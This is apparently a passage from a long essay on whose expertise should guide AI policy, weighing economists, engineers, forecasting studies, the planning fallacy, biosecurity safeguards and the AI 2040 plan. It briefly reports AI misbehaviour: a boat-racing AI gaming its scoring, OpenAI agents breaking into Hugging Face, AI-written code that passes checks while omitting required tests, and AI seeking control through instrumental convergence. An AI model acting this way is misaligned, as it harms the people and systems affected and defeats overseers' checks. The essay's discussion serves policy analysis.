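In a Bloomberg column in May 2023, the economist Tyler Cowen wrote that real expertise on AI's wider effects "does not lie with the AI experts themselves". His excerpts from the column in *Who are the real AI experts?*, a Marginal Revolution post, give national security specialists as an example. They routinely deal with serious dangers and study how the effects of a destructive act can spread through society and the economy, yet Cowen had not seen many of them quit to warn about AI. He is right that they know things about danger that a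 programmer doesn't, but the lack of resignations proves little. Coxon quit because he was helping to build something he feared, whereas a Pentagon analyst with the same fear has a good reason to stay.

Milton Mueller, a professor of public policy at Georgia Tech, has studied information technology policy for four decades. He told the university that computer scientists "often aren't good judges of the social and political implications of technology". He thinks they are so absorbed in how AI works, and so impressed by its success, that they overlook its social and historical context. Hinton's forecast about radiologists is an example. Mueller wants different rules for different uses of AI, with copyright law covering the data that developers scrape and the US Food and Drug Administration overseeing medical AI.

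Other critics blame the journalists who cover AI. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, has objected to "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle", according to the British magazine Prospect. The complaint is that journalists too readily believe people in the industry, whether they promise wonders or predict doom, and ignore critics or put them in a "sceptics box". Prospect's example is Hinton's appearance on the BBC's Newsnight on 9 September. When he called Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% "not unreasonable", the presenter replied, "Wow. Oh my god." It would have been more useful to ask how Hubinger arrived at the number. Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, fears that rules built around a "future fantasy" will distract governments from the technology already in use and the companies that control it.

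Bender and Stilgoe could be right about who gets attention even if the insiders are right about the danger. For example, a journalist may be too impressed by Hinton's Nobel Prize, but Hinton's estimate could still be sound. When Stilgoe calls powerful AI a fantasy, he is also taking a position on AI's capabilities, which is the subject machine-learning researchers know most about.

### A task force of technical experts

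Matthew Mittelsteadt, a computer scientist who worked on AI policy at the Mercatus Center, complains in *The Crisis of Technical Deference in AI Policy* (2023) that officials nearly always choose technologists to lead on AI. He counts only four people with nontechnical backgrounds among the 26 members of the White House's National AI Advisory Committee. He also quotes Cowen's column with approval, and Cowen is Mercatus's faculty director.

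But his category of technologists is very broad. On that committee it includes Silicon Valley executives, who needn't know how to build a neural network. He also describes the three witnesses at a May 2023 Senate hearing as computer scientists, but they were Sam Altman, who left university without finishing his computer science degree; Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist; and Christina Montgomery, a lawyer who was IBM's chief privacy officer. The senators seem to have deferred to prominence at least as much as to technical knowledge, which is closer to Bender's complaint than to Mittelsteadt's.

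Mittelsteadt's main example is a task force that Congress set up in 2020 to study a National AI Research Resource, a shared pool of computing power, data and tools for researchers and students. Congress required its twelve members to be "technical experts in artificial intelligence or related fields". Mittelsteadt thinks the underlying problem called for economists, because it concerned scarce resources, market design and the costs that keep newcomers out. The members wrote 104 pages, with detailed plans for running the resource, but only two paragraphs on the problem it was meant to solve. They assumed that the cost of computing kept outsiders from innovating in AI, but Mittelsteadt says market research suggests that it usually doesn't.

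The example proves less than Mittelsteadt wants it to. Congress had ordered many of those plans, because the law required a roadmap as well as advice on whether to build the resource. The Biden administration also provided an economist and a nontechnical policy expert to help. No group of economists did the same job, so the report can't be compared with one written by economists. Mittelsteadt's market research may also address the wrong question. Barriers to entry matter to companies that want to compete, but a university laboratory that can't afford to study large models has a problem even if start-ups can raise the money.

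Mittelsteadt's example shows that technical experts can design a solution in great detail without spending much time on whether the problem exists. A law that reserves all the seats on a task force for them makes this more likely. He doesn't claim that the resource is a bad idea or that the task force failed.

### Trespassing and kinds of expertise

In *Epistemic Trespassing*, Nathan Ballantyne (2019) examines experts who trespass by passing judgment on questions in a field where they lack expertise. His examples include Linus Pauling, who won a Nobel Prize in chemistry and later promoted large doses of vitamin C as a medical treatment. Trespassers often don't notice what they are doing because they lack the knowledge to see their mistakes.

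Ballantyne also discusses questions that belong to several fields at once. One such question is whether a halt to frontier training would reduce the risk of extinction, so anyone who answers it alone is trespassing in at least one field. Ballantyne recommends learning the other field or working with people who know it, and being less confident in the meantime.

This applies to the critics too. In *The Myth of AGI*, Mueller traces fears of an AI catastrophe to three connected fallacies, partly for technical reasons. According to Georgia Tech, he argues that computer scientists can reprogram a system that misbehaves, that an AI would need something like robots and its own power source to escape human control, and that the laws of physics rule out an all-powerful machine. He describes an AI that learned to play a boat-racing game and scored more points by going in circles than it could have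 by winning the race. He attributes this to a glitch in how the designers awarded points, not to autonomy.

That is a fair description of the game. But whether engineers could find and fix a similar fault in a much more capable system before it did harm is a question about machine learning. Hubinger, who works on it, says his company has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

In *Rethinking Expertise* (2007), the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguish contributory expertise, the ability to do a job, from interactional expertise, the ability to discuss it fluently with people who do it. Collins had spent years among physicists who study gravitational waves, without doing any of their physics. When he and a specialist answered the same written questions, most of the physicists who compared the answers couldn't tell which were his. A lawyer can therefore learn enough about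 AI to draft a sensible rule without being able to train a model, and an engineer can learn enough law to help. Both need long contact with the other profession, however famous they are in their own.

Some people also have relevant expertise without credentials. Collins and Evans discuss sheep farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England, where rain brought down fallout from the Chernobyl nuclear accident in 1986. The government expected its restrictions on selling sheep to last three weeks, because its scientists had relied on their knowledge of a different kind of soil, but some restrictions lasted until 2012. The farmers knew how their sheep grazed and how hill farms worked, but officials mostly ignored them. The scientists understood radioactive caesium, but they also needed to understand hill farming. People writing rules for AI in hospitals similarly need to draw on what nurses know.

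### Choosing between Hinton and LeCun

A legislator who knows no machine learning still has to decide whom to believe when AI experts contradict each other. Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?*, lists five kinds of evidence that a novice can use:

- the arguments that the experts give
- how many other experts agree with them
- their credentials, and what third parties think of them
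- their interests and biases
- their track records.

Hinton and Yann LeCun are both technical experts in AI, but they disagree about its risks. LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, dismisses the extinction risk that Hinton puts at 10% to 20%.

Hinton relies on instrumental convergence, which implies that an AI could seek control without wanting power for its own sake. LeCun, like Pinker, argues that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate, and adds that engineers can build in limits and gradually improve them, as they did with jet engines. A novice can see that Hinton has an answer to the argument about desire, and that the remaining dispute is whether the limits would hold. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without showing any wish to dominate it, which slightly supports Hinton's case. But judging whether better limits would hold requires technical knowledge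 that the novice lacks.

The number of researchers who disagree with LeCun counts against him. About half of those in AI Impacts' latest survey gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or something comparably bad. Goldman warns, however, that additional believers add little evidence if they have simply adopted someone else's view, and Hinton has influenced much of the field. That influence clearly has limits, since LeCun worked in Hinton's laboratory early in his career and still disagrees with him.

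Hinton, LeCun and Bengio have nearly equal credentials. They shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, and Hinton also has a Nobel Prize. Both prizes were for work on neural networks, so they don't show how well anyone judges extinction risk.

LeCun's job at Meta gave him a reason to play down the danger, and he has since founded a company to develop an alternative to language models. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely. This counts only slightly in Hinton's favour, because people without a financial motive can also be wrong.

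Goldman values track records because someone who can't follow the astronomy can still see whether an eclipse happens on the predicted day. Hinton and LeCun were right to back neural networks for years when most of their colleagues had given up on them. Hinton was later wrong about radiologists. LeCun said in 2022 that no model trained only on text would learn that an object on a table moves when somebody pushes the table, but chatbots were soon answering such questions correctly. Neither man has a track record of predicting harm on the scale they disagree about.

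Overall, Goldman's evidence leans towards Hinton. It gives a legislator good reason to reject LeCun's confidence that the risk is negligible, but not to adopt Hinton's figure. It is even less useful for deciding policy. In 2024 Hinton and Bengio supported SB 1047, a California bill to impose safety duties on developers of the largest models, and LeCun opposed it. A legislator could not judge whether the bill would work from Goldman's evidence about their work on neural networks.

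### Do economists forecast better?

An experiment at METR allows a direct comparison of how well economists and AI researchers predict AI's effects. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 programmers to complete 246 tasks on large open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. A random draw decided whether they could use AI on each task. The researchers described the experiment in detail to 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts, and offered to pay them for accurate forecasts of the result.

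| Source of the figure | Change in completion time with AI |
| --- | --- |
| Economists' forecast | 39% less |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 38% less |
| Programmers' forecast before the tasks | 24% less |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

The economists missed by 58 percentage points and the machine-learning experts by 57, so training in economics did not help. Their mistake was understandable, because earlier experiments on simpler, artificial tasks had found speed-ups of 21% and 56%.

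The programmers' error is more surprising because they had contributory expertise and could predict fairly well which tasks would take longest. Yet after finishing the work, they still believed AI had saved them time. They couldn't see how long the same tasks would have taken without AI, so they never got the clear feedback that Kahneman and Klein think intuition needs.

This was one forecast about 16 people on mature projects with high standards, and Becker and colleagues warn against generalising from it. The result may also have quickly gone out of date. In August 2025 METR began a second experiment with newer tools (METR, 2026). Ten of the original programmers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. For 47 new recruits the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more, so both intervals include no effect.

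METR considers these data unreliable and thinks the true savings are probably larger. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they held back tasks for the same reason. The economists and machine-learning experts may therefore have predicted the right direction, but too early.

Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers. Their median estimates were that AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how the question about value was worded. The estimates may differ because people use AI for tasks that previously weren't worth doing. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR also examined seven responses that reported gains of ten times or more. It could see the work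 behind two of them and judged both claims to be exaggerated.

These errors matter for policy because Amodei cites AI's growing role in building its successors as a reason to slow down. People inside the companies see that work first, but they may misjudge how much AI speeds it up. METR suggests that companies ask managers or productivity researchers about such speedups rather than the people doing the work. Those specialists could correct the insiders without knowing more about AI.

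*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger comparison, covering the whole US economy. From October 2025 to February 2026, the researchers collected forecasts from 69 economists, 52 AI professionals, superforecasters and members of the public. On average, the economists gave a 61% chance that AI would make moderate or rapid progress by 2030, and the AI professionals gave 62%. Both groups' median forecast for annual economic growth up to 2030 was 2.5%, only slightly above the recent rate.

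The groups differed more when the researchers told them to assume rapid progress, with AI surpassing people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030. The economists then expected growth of 3.5% a year in the late 2040s, and the AI professionals expected 5.3%. Despite predicting faster growth, the AI professionals expected higher unemployment in 2050 (8%, against the economists' 6%) and a lower median household income ($95,000, against $100,000).

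Views differed more within each profession than between the two. A quarter of the economists put the chance of slow progress at about 17% or less, and another quarter put it at 60% or more. Karger and colleagues attributed most of the disagreement about the economy to different views of how very capable AI would affect it, and less to different views of how soon such AI would arrive.

A rough calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose an economist gives rapid progress a 14% chance and expects growth of 3.5% in that case and 2.5% overall. They must then expect about 2.34% if progress is slower. Doubling the chance of rapid progress raises the overall forecast to 2.66%. Keeping the chance at 14% but using the AI professionals' forecast of 5.3% growth under rapid progress raises it more, to 2.75%.

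Most of the disagreement among economists comes from how technology affects growth and jobs, which is their own subject. This weakens the case for governments simply asking economists instead.

The study also shows the limits of economists' authority over policy. Of the six policies in the survey, they expected a federal job guarantee to raise labour force participation the most, yet only 14% of them supported it, compared with 57% of the public. Their forecast is expert evidence, but their opposition also reflects judgments about how much such a gain is worth.

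Nobody yet knows which group forecast better. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, the researchers say they will find out as the forecasts come due. The results won't cleanly compare engineers with economists, because 25 of the 52 AI professionals work on policy. Fewer than 3% of the experts the researchers contacted were in the final sample.

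### Where technical knowledge is necessary

Some policy questions are technical. For example, a law might forbid companies from releasing a model that can help someone make a biological weapon. Legislators would then need to know whether a model that fails a test lacks the ability or whether the testers asked it badly.

Becker and colleagues describe a less dangerous example of the same problem. In early results on some of the projects in their trial, AI agents often wrote code that did its main job but left out documentation and tests that the projects required. A check of only whether the code worked would have passed contributions that weren't ready to use. Someone who doesn't know how such checks work could easily write a law that relies on the wrong measure.

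Verifying compliance with a treaty also takes technical knowledge. If a treaty limits the computing power a company may use for training, engineers have to judge whether inspectors could tell training from ordinary use, or notice a training run divided among several data centres. Diplomats can negotiate the inspectors' right to enter a building, but they need engineers to tell them whether the visit would reveal anything.

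Many proposals already have authors from several fields. Hinton and Bengio's *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (*Science*, 2024) included the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, the public policy scholar Lan Xue and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman among its authors. This partly answers the charge that AI scientists write policy alone. But scientists can choose lawyers who already agree with them, and a list of names doesn't show whether a lawyer's objections changed the draft.

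Cowen says openly that his alternative doesn't rest on expertise either. He assumes that decentralised societies are fairly robust, that the world has survived major technological upheavals before, that national rivalries will continue, and that intellectuals too easily talk themselves into expecting doom. He concludes that the best way to make AI safe is to build it and deal with problems along the way. He acknowledges that many critics of AI start from different assumptions, and asks who the experts are on which assumptions are more realistic.

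That question is as much a problem for Cowen as for Hinton. Cowen can use economics to explain how markets absorbed electricity, but the dispute is about whether AI resembles electricity. If nobody is an expert on the priors, his advice to keep building needs as much justification as Coxon's suggestion of a temporary ban.

Specialists can still test some of the prior beliefs. Historians can examine how societies coped with earlier technologies, and people who study China can judge whether its government would keep an agreement.

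## Do experts overrate their ability to plan?

A team of engineers, economists and China specialists could still trust its own plan too much. Critics who say that AI experts overrate their planning can mean any of four things:

- People underestimate how much time, money and trouble their own plans will take, even when similar plans have overrun. Psychologists call this the planning fallacy.
- Experts overestimate how well interventions work, including those that other people carry out.
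- No central planner can gather the knowledge that a good plan would need. Economists call this the knowledge problem.
- Plans provoke reactions that defeat them.

Experiments and project records support the claims about schedules and interventions, while the claims about knowledge and reactions rest more on theory and history. A law can avoid one of these problems and still run into another. For example, an agency might finish its rules on time, but companies might then move abroad to escape them.

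### Late theses and expensive railways

Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 psychology students who were finishing their honours theses when they would hand them in. On average the students predicted 34 days and took 56. When they imagined everything going as badly as possible, they predicted 49 days, and fewer than half met even that date. These averages leave out four students who still hadn't finished two semesters later, so the true average delay was longer. Students who predicted later dates generally did finish later, so the predictions were still somewhat informative.

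The researchers found the same optimism about everyday tasks. Another group of students expected to finish pieces of schoolwork in 5.8 days and took 10.7. They were 74% sure of meeting their predictions but met only 37% of them. When students thought aloud while predicting, 71% of their thoughts were about how the work would go, 7% were about similar work in the past and 3% were about what might go wrong. In one experiment, the bias disappeared when the researchers told students to connect their past experience to the prediction. People who predicted when somebody else would finish guessed too late.

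These results apply most directly to promises that AI developers make about their own research. When Amodei says that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk, he is partly predicting how fast his own company will work. An outsider might be less optimistic. But the method that improved the students' predictions is hard to apply here, because nobody has ever finished aligning a superintelligence.

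The planning fallacy is a reason for legislators to start earlier. The students took about 1.6 times as long as they expected. If Congress were equally optimistic, rules it planned to finish within Hinton's deadline of about a year would take nearly 20 months. Deadlines might help, since 81% of the students who had an external deadline for their schoolwork met it, though only 39% finished by the time they had predicted. But an agency can meet a deadline by doing poor work.

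Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects at Oxford, has found similar optimism among professionals. According to The Economist's *Why do big projects go wrong* (2023), only 8.5% of the more than 16,000 projects in his database met their original estimates of cost and time, and 0.5% also delivered the promised benefits. By then, HS2, a British high-speed railway, had doubled in cost and lost parts of its route, even though Flyvbjerg's team had helped assess its risks.

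*Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013), which Flyvbjerg co-wrote, offers two explanations. Planners may sincerely believe their forecasts, or they may hide bad news to get a project approved. In AI policy, deception could distort cost estimates in either direction, because a bill's sponsor has a reason to understate the cost to companies and a company that opposes the bill has a reason to exaggerate it.

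The economist Albert Hirschman thought that ignorance of a project's difficulties could be useful, because people who knew them in advance would never start. His argument works only if projects usually turn out to be worth their unexpected cost. The Cato Institute's *Megaprojects* cites a study of the Channel Tunnel that concluded the British economy would have been better off without the tunnel, and *Delusion and Deception* reports that benefits often fall short by half.

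Setting up an agency or a system for inspecting data centres is more like building a railway than banning a particular act is, since a ban doesn't require the government to build anything. If the agency that Sanders and Casar propose were late with its rules, as new projects usually are, their pause would last longer and cost more than its supporters expected.

### How well experts predict what works

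A nudge is a small change in how people are offered a choice, such as a simpler form or a reminder letter. It doesn't ban anything or change financial incentives. Governments have set up "nudge units" to test such changes in randomised trials. DellaVigna and Linos (2020), in *RCTs to Scale*, collected 126 trials from two of these units in the United States, covering 23 million people. On average, a nudge raised the share of people who did what the government wanted by 1.4 percentage points, from about 17%. Before publishing this result, DellaVigna and Linos asked 237 people to guess it.

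| Source of the figure | Effect of an average nudge, in percentage points |
| --- | --- |
| Researchers who had run no field experiments (median) | 5.0 |
| All forecasters (median) | 4.0 |
| Researchers who had run at least five (median) | 3.5 |
| Staff of nudge units (median) | 1.95 |
| Measured result | 1.4 |

The forecasters had probably learned about nudges from academic journals, where the average effect was 8.7 points. DellaVigna and Linos estimate that researchers write up and publish only about one in ten trials that find no significant effect, so people who rely on journals see mostly successes. The nudge-unit staff had seen the failures too, but they underestimated the average effect in the journals, guessing 3.3 points. This suggests that they knew their own trials well but weren't better judges in general.

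Bowen (2022), in *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists*, compared the predictions of 640 behavioural scientists in five studies with simple rules. In all three studies of nudges, the scientists did worse than a rule that no nudge has any effect. In one of them, 90 practitioners overestimated the effects of all 53 nudges on visits to a gym chain. They predicted that the nudges would get members to make an extra 2.5 visits a week on average, but the real gain was about one visit every six weeks.

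Bowen also analysed forecasts of individual trials from DellaVigna and Linos's data, and found that even scientists who had run more than five trials overestimated the effects by 2.2 points. This is consistent with the good result for nudge-unit staff, because Bowen defined experience by how many trials people had run, not by where they worked. Running some experiments seems to help less than seeing all the results in one setting.

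Predicting no effect was more accurate than the experts' forecasts, but acting on that prediction would often have been a mistake. Text messages reminding people to get a flu vaccine led to about two more vaccinations per hundred people. That was less than half of what the experts predicted, but the messages cost very little. An expert can therefore overestimate a policy's effect and still be right to recommend it.

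AI laws can impose fines or licence requirements, which give companies a much stronger reason to change than a nudge such as a letter does. But AI researchers have seen the results of even fewer AI laws than the inexperienced forecasters had seen of nudges. Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, asked 76 experts how effective they thought various safety measures would be. Officials can use such answers to help decide what to try, but the nudge studies are a reason not to use them to estimate what a measure will achieve.

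The two hypothetical policies in the discussion of break-even probabilities each removed a fifth of the risk. If experts had overrated them by nearly three times, as the median forecaster overrated nudges, each would really remove about a fifteenth. The costly policy would then be worth its cost only if the risk were above 7.5%, up from 2.5%, so the tournament experts' 3% would no longer justify it. The threshold for the cheap policy would rise from 0.05% to 0.15%, still below the superforecasters' 0.38%. If the costs also doubled, as HS2's did, the thresholds would be 15% and 0.3%, and the cheap policy would still narrowly pass. Nobody has measured how much experts overrate AI laws, but an error of this size would weaken the case for an expensive policy far more than the case for a cheap one.

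### Safeguards against engineered epidemics

Experts have rarely put numbers on how much a particular AI policy would reduce a particular harm. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes one exception, a 2025 study of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. They estimated the chance that people would accidentally or deliberately cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028.

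The median expert put this at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments, and to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a live influenza virus.

The institute then asked what would happen in the influenza scenario if governments and companies added safeguards. Developers would have to keep their most capable models closed, instead of letting anyone download them, and protect them against jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions). Companies that make genetic material to order would have to screen their customers and orders. With these safeguards, the experts' median estimate of the risk fell from 1.25% to 0.4%, a reduction of about two-thirds.

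That is a much larger share than the one-fifth in the hypothetical policies, but the question assumed that legislatures had passed the safeguards and that someone was enforcing them. If the chance of that were only 50%, the expected reduction would be about a third. Biologists are well qualified to judge what screening would catch, but their training doesn't help them much in predicting whether every major economy will require it.

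The experts' forecasts of AI's abilities were already out of date. Most participants thought AI wouldn't match the top virologists before 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025.

Forecasters made the opposite mistake about how much AI would help people in a real laboratory. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues describe a randomised trial by the nonprofit Active Site. Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three tasks needed to reconstruct a virus. Some could use only the internet, and others could also use the language models available in summer 2025. Before the results were known, 77 superforecasters and experts predicted them.

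| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Median forecast, all groups | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual share who completed all three tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists were the least accurate, perhaps because people who do laboratory work every day forget how hard it is for beginners. But only 17 of them took part, and the differences between groups could be due to chance. The trial was also small, and its percentages amount to about five successes without language models and four with them. A moderate benefit is therefore still possible, and newer models may help more.

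Even so, the results suggest that the experts had overestimated how well a high test score indicates danger. After seeing the results, the forecasters lowered their median estimate of the risk of a major outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%. If AI adds less to the risk than they had thought, safeguards on AI can also reduce the risk by less.

The trial measured how well people forecast the effect of AI, but not how well they forecast the effect of safeguards. Researchers could partly test the latter by giving some novices a model with safeguards and others a model without them.

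### What planners can't know

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that the facts an economic planner needs are scattered among millions of people, many of whom couldn't write them down if asked. In his example, a source of tin disappears, the price rises, and people who use tin begin to save it without knowing why it has become scarce. A planner would have to find all those people and work out which could best do without tin.

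In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James Scott describes what can happen when officials ignore local knowledge. He tells how German foresters in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries replaced mixed woodland with straight rows of a single species, which were easier to count and cut. The first crop grew very well, but later ones were disappointing because the soil had depended on the undergrowth and variety that the foresters had cleared away. A crop took about 80 years to grow, so the foresters who made the mistake died before its effects appeared.

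How much this matters for AI law depends on what the law tries to control. An official who had to approve every use of AI in schools and hospitals would need a lot of knowledge that only teachers and nurses have. An official enforcing a rule that developers must test their largest models before release would need to know about only a handful of companies. Hayek accepted simple rules of this kind. In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944) he wrote that a government could ban poisonous substances, or require precautions in using them, without giving up competition.

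A halt to frontier training would also be a simple rule, but nobody knows how much benefit people would lose. The benefits of a better model would be spread over millions of people, some of whom don't yet know what they would use it for. The knowledge problem is therefore mainly a reason to distrust estimates of the lost benefits, and has less bearing on estimates of the danger.

The argument doesn't fully justify leaving AI to the market either. The price of a chatbot subscription reflects what buyers and sellers know about their own costs and needs, but not the risk to people who never bought one. Scott's worst examples, such as Soviet collective farms, also involved an authoritarian state and people too weak to resist it. A national law that courts and voters can challenge is less dangerous than those schemes, though a powerful worldwide agency might be harder to correct.

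### Warnings that backfire

In 2025 Ben Landau-Taylor argued in Palladium, a political magazine, that people who warn about superintelligence bring about what they fear. He says they inspired the founding of OpenAI and other leading AI companies by spreading the belief that superintelligence was achievable and supremely powerful. He thinks they are now making the same mistake with governments. If they convince the US government that AI is the key to humanity's future and too dangerous for private companies, he argues, it will direct the research towards military uses rather than stop it.

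His history of the companies is largely right. Sam Altman wrote on Twitter in 2023 that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and most pessimistic people to warn about AI, had helped DeepMind get funding and had been "critical in the decision to start openai". In 2015 Altman had emailed Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because of concerns about safety.

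It is less clear that the warnings caused the technology itself. Hinton and two of his students showed the power of large neural networks in an image-recognition contest in 2012, before OpenAI existed. In 2017, Google researchers working on translation published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Neither advance depended on a fear of superintelligence, and technology companies had commercial reasons to use both. The warnings probably changed who leads the race and may have started it a few years early, but a similar race would probably have happened anyway.

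Landau-Taylor uses precedent to predict what governments will do. He says that for the past hundred years, whenever the US government became convinced that a new technology was powerful and important, it developed the technology for military purposes. The atomic bomb is a good example. In 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, written largely by the physicist Leo Szilard, warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build one. Germany never came close, but the United States succeeded, and in 1945 Szilard petitioned against using the bomb on Japan.

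Other cases fit less well. The US Army developed biological weapons from 1943, but President Nixon ended the offensive programme in 1969, and an international treaty banning such weapons followed in 1972. When scientists warned about genetic engineering in the 1970s, the government responded mainly with safety guidelines. Governments seem keenest on weapons they expect to control. A president who heard only that superintelligence was powerful would want to build it first, but would have little reason to build it after concluding that nobody could control it. Trump's fear that a slowdown would help China suggests that Landau-Taylor is right to worry about which message gets through.

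But staying silent would achieve less now than it might have ten years ago. Generals can see that AI has military uses without Hinton's warnings, because OpenAI's agents have publicly broken into another company. Such warnings may still add to the generals' interest in AI, but they are also the main reason anyone in government is considering limits.

Landau-Taylor is also very sure of his own political forecast. He thinks predictions about when superintelligence will arrive have no solid basis, yet he says that the strategy of those who warn about it "cannot possibly work". Predicting how a government will react to a new idea is at least as hard, as Tetlock's political experts found. He also claims that, apart from Yudkowsky, nobody who wants a slowdown can explain how it would lead to more care. But Amodei does explain this, saying that alignment researchers would have more time, though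 that might not be enough.

### A plan that runs to 2040

On 9 July 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, published a detailed plan for avoiding disaster. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the group thinks people can't prevent superintelligence but can delay it until the world is ready. *AI 2040*, the group's announcement of the plan, calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the plan's scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the US and Chinese governments jointly delay it until 2040.

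Hamamoto's *What Is AI 2040?* notes that the recommended course, Plan A, fills 90 pages and goes year by year from 2027, and that the group also describes alternatives, Plans B, C, D and S. Antoine Buteau's *AI 2040 Is a Governance Plan, Not a Forecast* sums up Plan A as a treaty on computing power instead of voluntary promises by AI companies. At least seven things have to go right for Plan A to succeed.

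| Step | Knowledge needed to judge it |
| --- | --- |
| US and Chinese leaders accept in time that superintelligence is near and dangerous | Politics |
| The two governments agree on limits | Diplomacy |
| Inspectors can detect secret training of more powerful models | Mostly technical |
| The limits still work as researchers find ways to do more with less computing power | Mostly technical |
| Companies comply, and governments don't seize them for projects of their own | Firms and politics |
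| The agreement lasts until 2040 | Politics |
| Researchers use the time to build AI that people can safely trust | Technical |

Four of the seven depend mainly on how governments and companies will behave. In a comment on the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader praised the plan's detail but wrote that the plan seems to assume American leaders will have adopted the AI safety community's view of the problem by 2028. The same reader thought the government might simply take over the AI companies, which doesn't happen in the scenario. On the Effective Altruism Forum's *AI 2040* thread, another reader suspected that much of the plan was too "out there" to persuade policymakers.

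The agreement would also have to survive the American presidential elections of 2028, 2032 and 2036. The United States left the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018, after one change of president.

The technical steps are uncertain too. The plan relies on AI systems eventually becoming wise enough to take over many of the remaining decisions. On the Alignment Forum's *AI 2040* page, one of the plan's authors agreed that this "may be very difficult and not happen by default" and wished the group had thought about it more carefully.

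Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) recommends the team behind the plan partly for the "eerie accuracy" of team member Daniel Kokotajlo's predictions about 2021 to 2025. That accuracy is a good reason to listen to him about AI's capabilities, but a weaker reason to trust a plan that depends on the US and Chinese governments. *AI 2027* was about right on how far AI would automate programming by early 2026, but it also predicted that China's government would bring the country's AI projects together by the middle of that year, which apparently hasn't happened.

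If a plan needs five independent steps and each has an 80% chance of success, the whole plan has about a 33% chance (0.8⁵). With seven steps, the chance falls to about 21%. For a five-step plan to have an 80% chance, each step would need about a 96% chance. People tend to judge a detailed plan by how plausible each step sounds, so they can easily miss how quickly these risks add up.

The calculation can also make a plan look worse than it is, because the steps usually aren't independent. Two governments that took the danger seriously enough to sign a treaty would also be more likely to keep it. Large projects show the same pattern. The Cato Institute article estimates that one megaproject in ten meets its budget, one in ten its schedule and one in ten its promised benefits, and multiplies these to get one complete success in a thousand. The figure in Flyvbjerg's database is one in 200. The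 database covers a wider range of projects, which may explain part of the difference, but projects that are well run in one way also tend to be well run in others.

Any plan can look hopeless if it is split into enough steps, and so can any argument that AI is dangerous. Landau-Taylor lists six premises behind the fear of superintelligence. If each had an independent 80% chance of being true, the chance that all six were true would be only 26%, but few people would ignore a 26% chance that the argument for expecting human extinction was sound.

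It also matters when a plan fails. If Washington and Beijing never agree to Plan A, little is lost beyond the effort of proposing it. If they agree and the agreement collapses in 2036, the chips and ideas accumulated by then could make the race that follows faster than the one the agreement prevented. A government considering the plan needs to know the chance of a late failure as well as the chance of success.

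The group calls Plan A "the least bad plan we currently know of", so a fair critic has to compare it with the alternatives. A plan with a 33% chance of success would still be worth trying if the others had a 10% chance and its failure did no extra harm.

### Correcting mistakes in time

The alternative of leaving AI to the companies also relies on planning. Someone who opposes new rules has to expect the companies to keep control of their systems while competing, though by Hubinger's account Anthropic still lacks a plan for superintelligence. The planning fallacy applies to company researchers at least as much as to officials, because the researchers are predicting their own work. Cowen's advice to build AI and deal with problems along the way also assumes somebody will be able to deal with them.

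The evidence counts more heavily against complicated plans than against simple ones. A rule that developers must report serious accidents might depend on only two things, companies noticing the accidents and reporting them. If each has an 80% chance of happening, the rule has a 64% chance of working, and legislators can change it if it fails. In *How Big Things Get Done*, the book that The Economist's article discusses, Flyvbjerg and Dan Gardner report that solar power projects go over budget by about 1% on average and nuclear power stations by 120%. A solar farm repeats the same small unit many times, so builders can learn from the first panels before they install the rest. A government could similarly try an inspection method at a few data centres before basing a treaty on it.

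The political scientist Charles Lindblom gave a general defence of small policy steps in *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959). He thought officials could never list every goal and compare every option for a complicated problem. In practice they compare a few policies that differ only slightly from the current one, try one, and adjust it when they see the results. Their mistakes stay small, and they don't need a complete theory of society.

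This is sensible advice for most policies, including most AI policies. But it assumes that officials will notice a mistake and have time to correct it. The sceptics and the worried group in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration disagreed about whether they would. If a dangerous ability doubled every six months and officials took two years to find and fix an error in a law, the ability would be sixteen times as great by the time the corrected law took effect.

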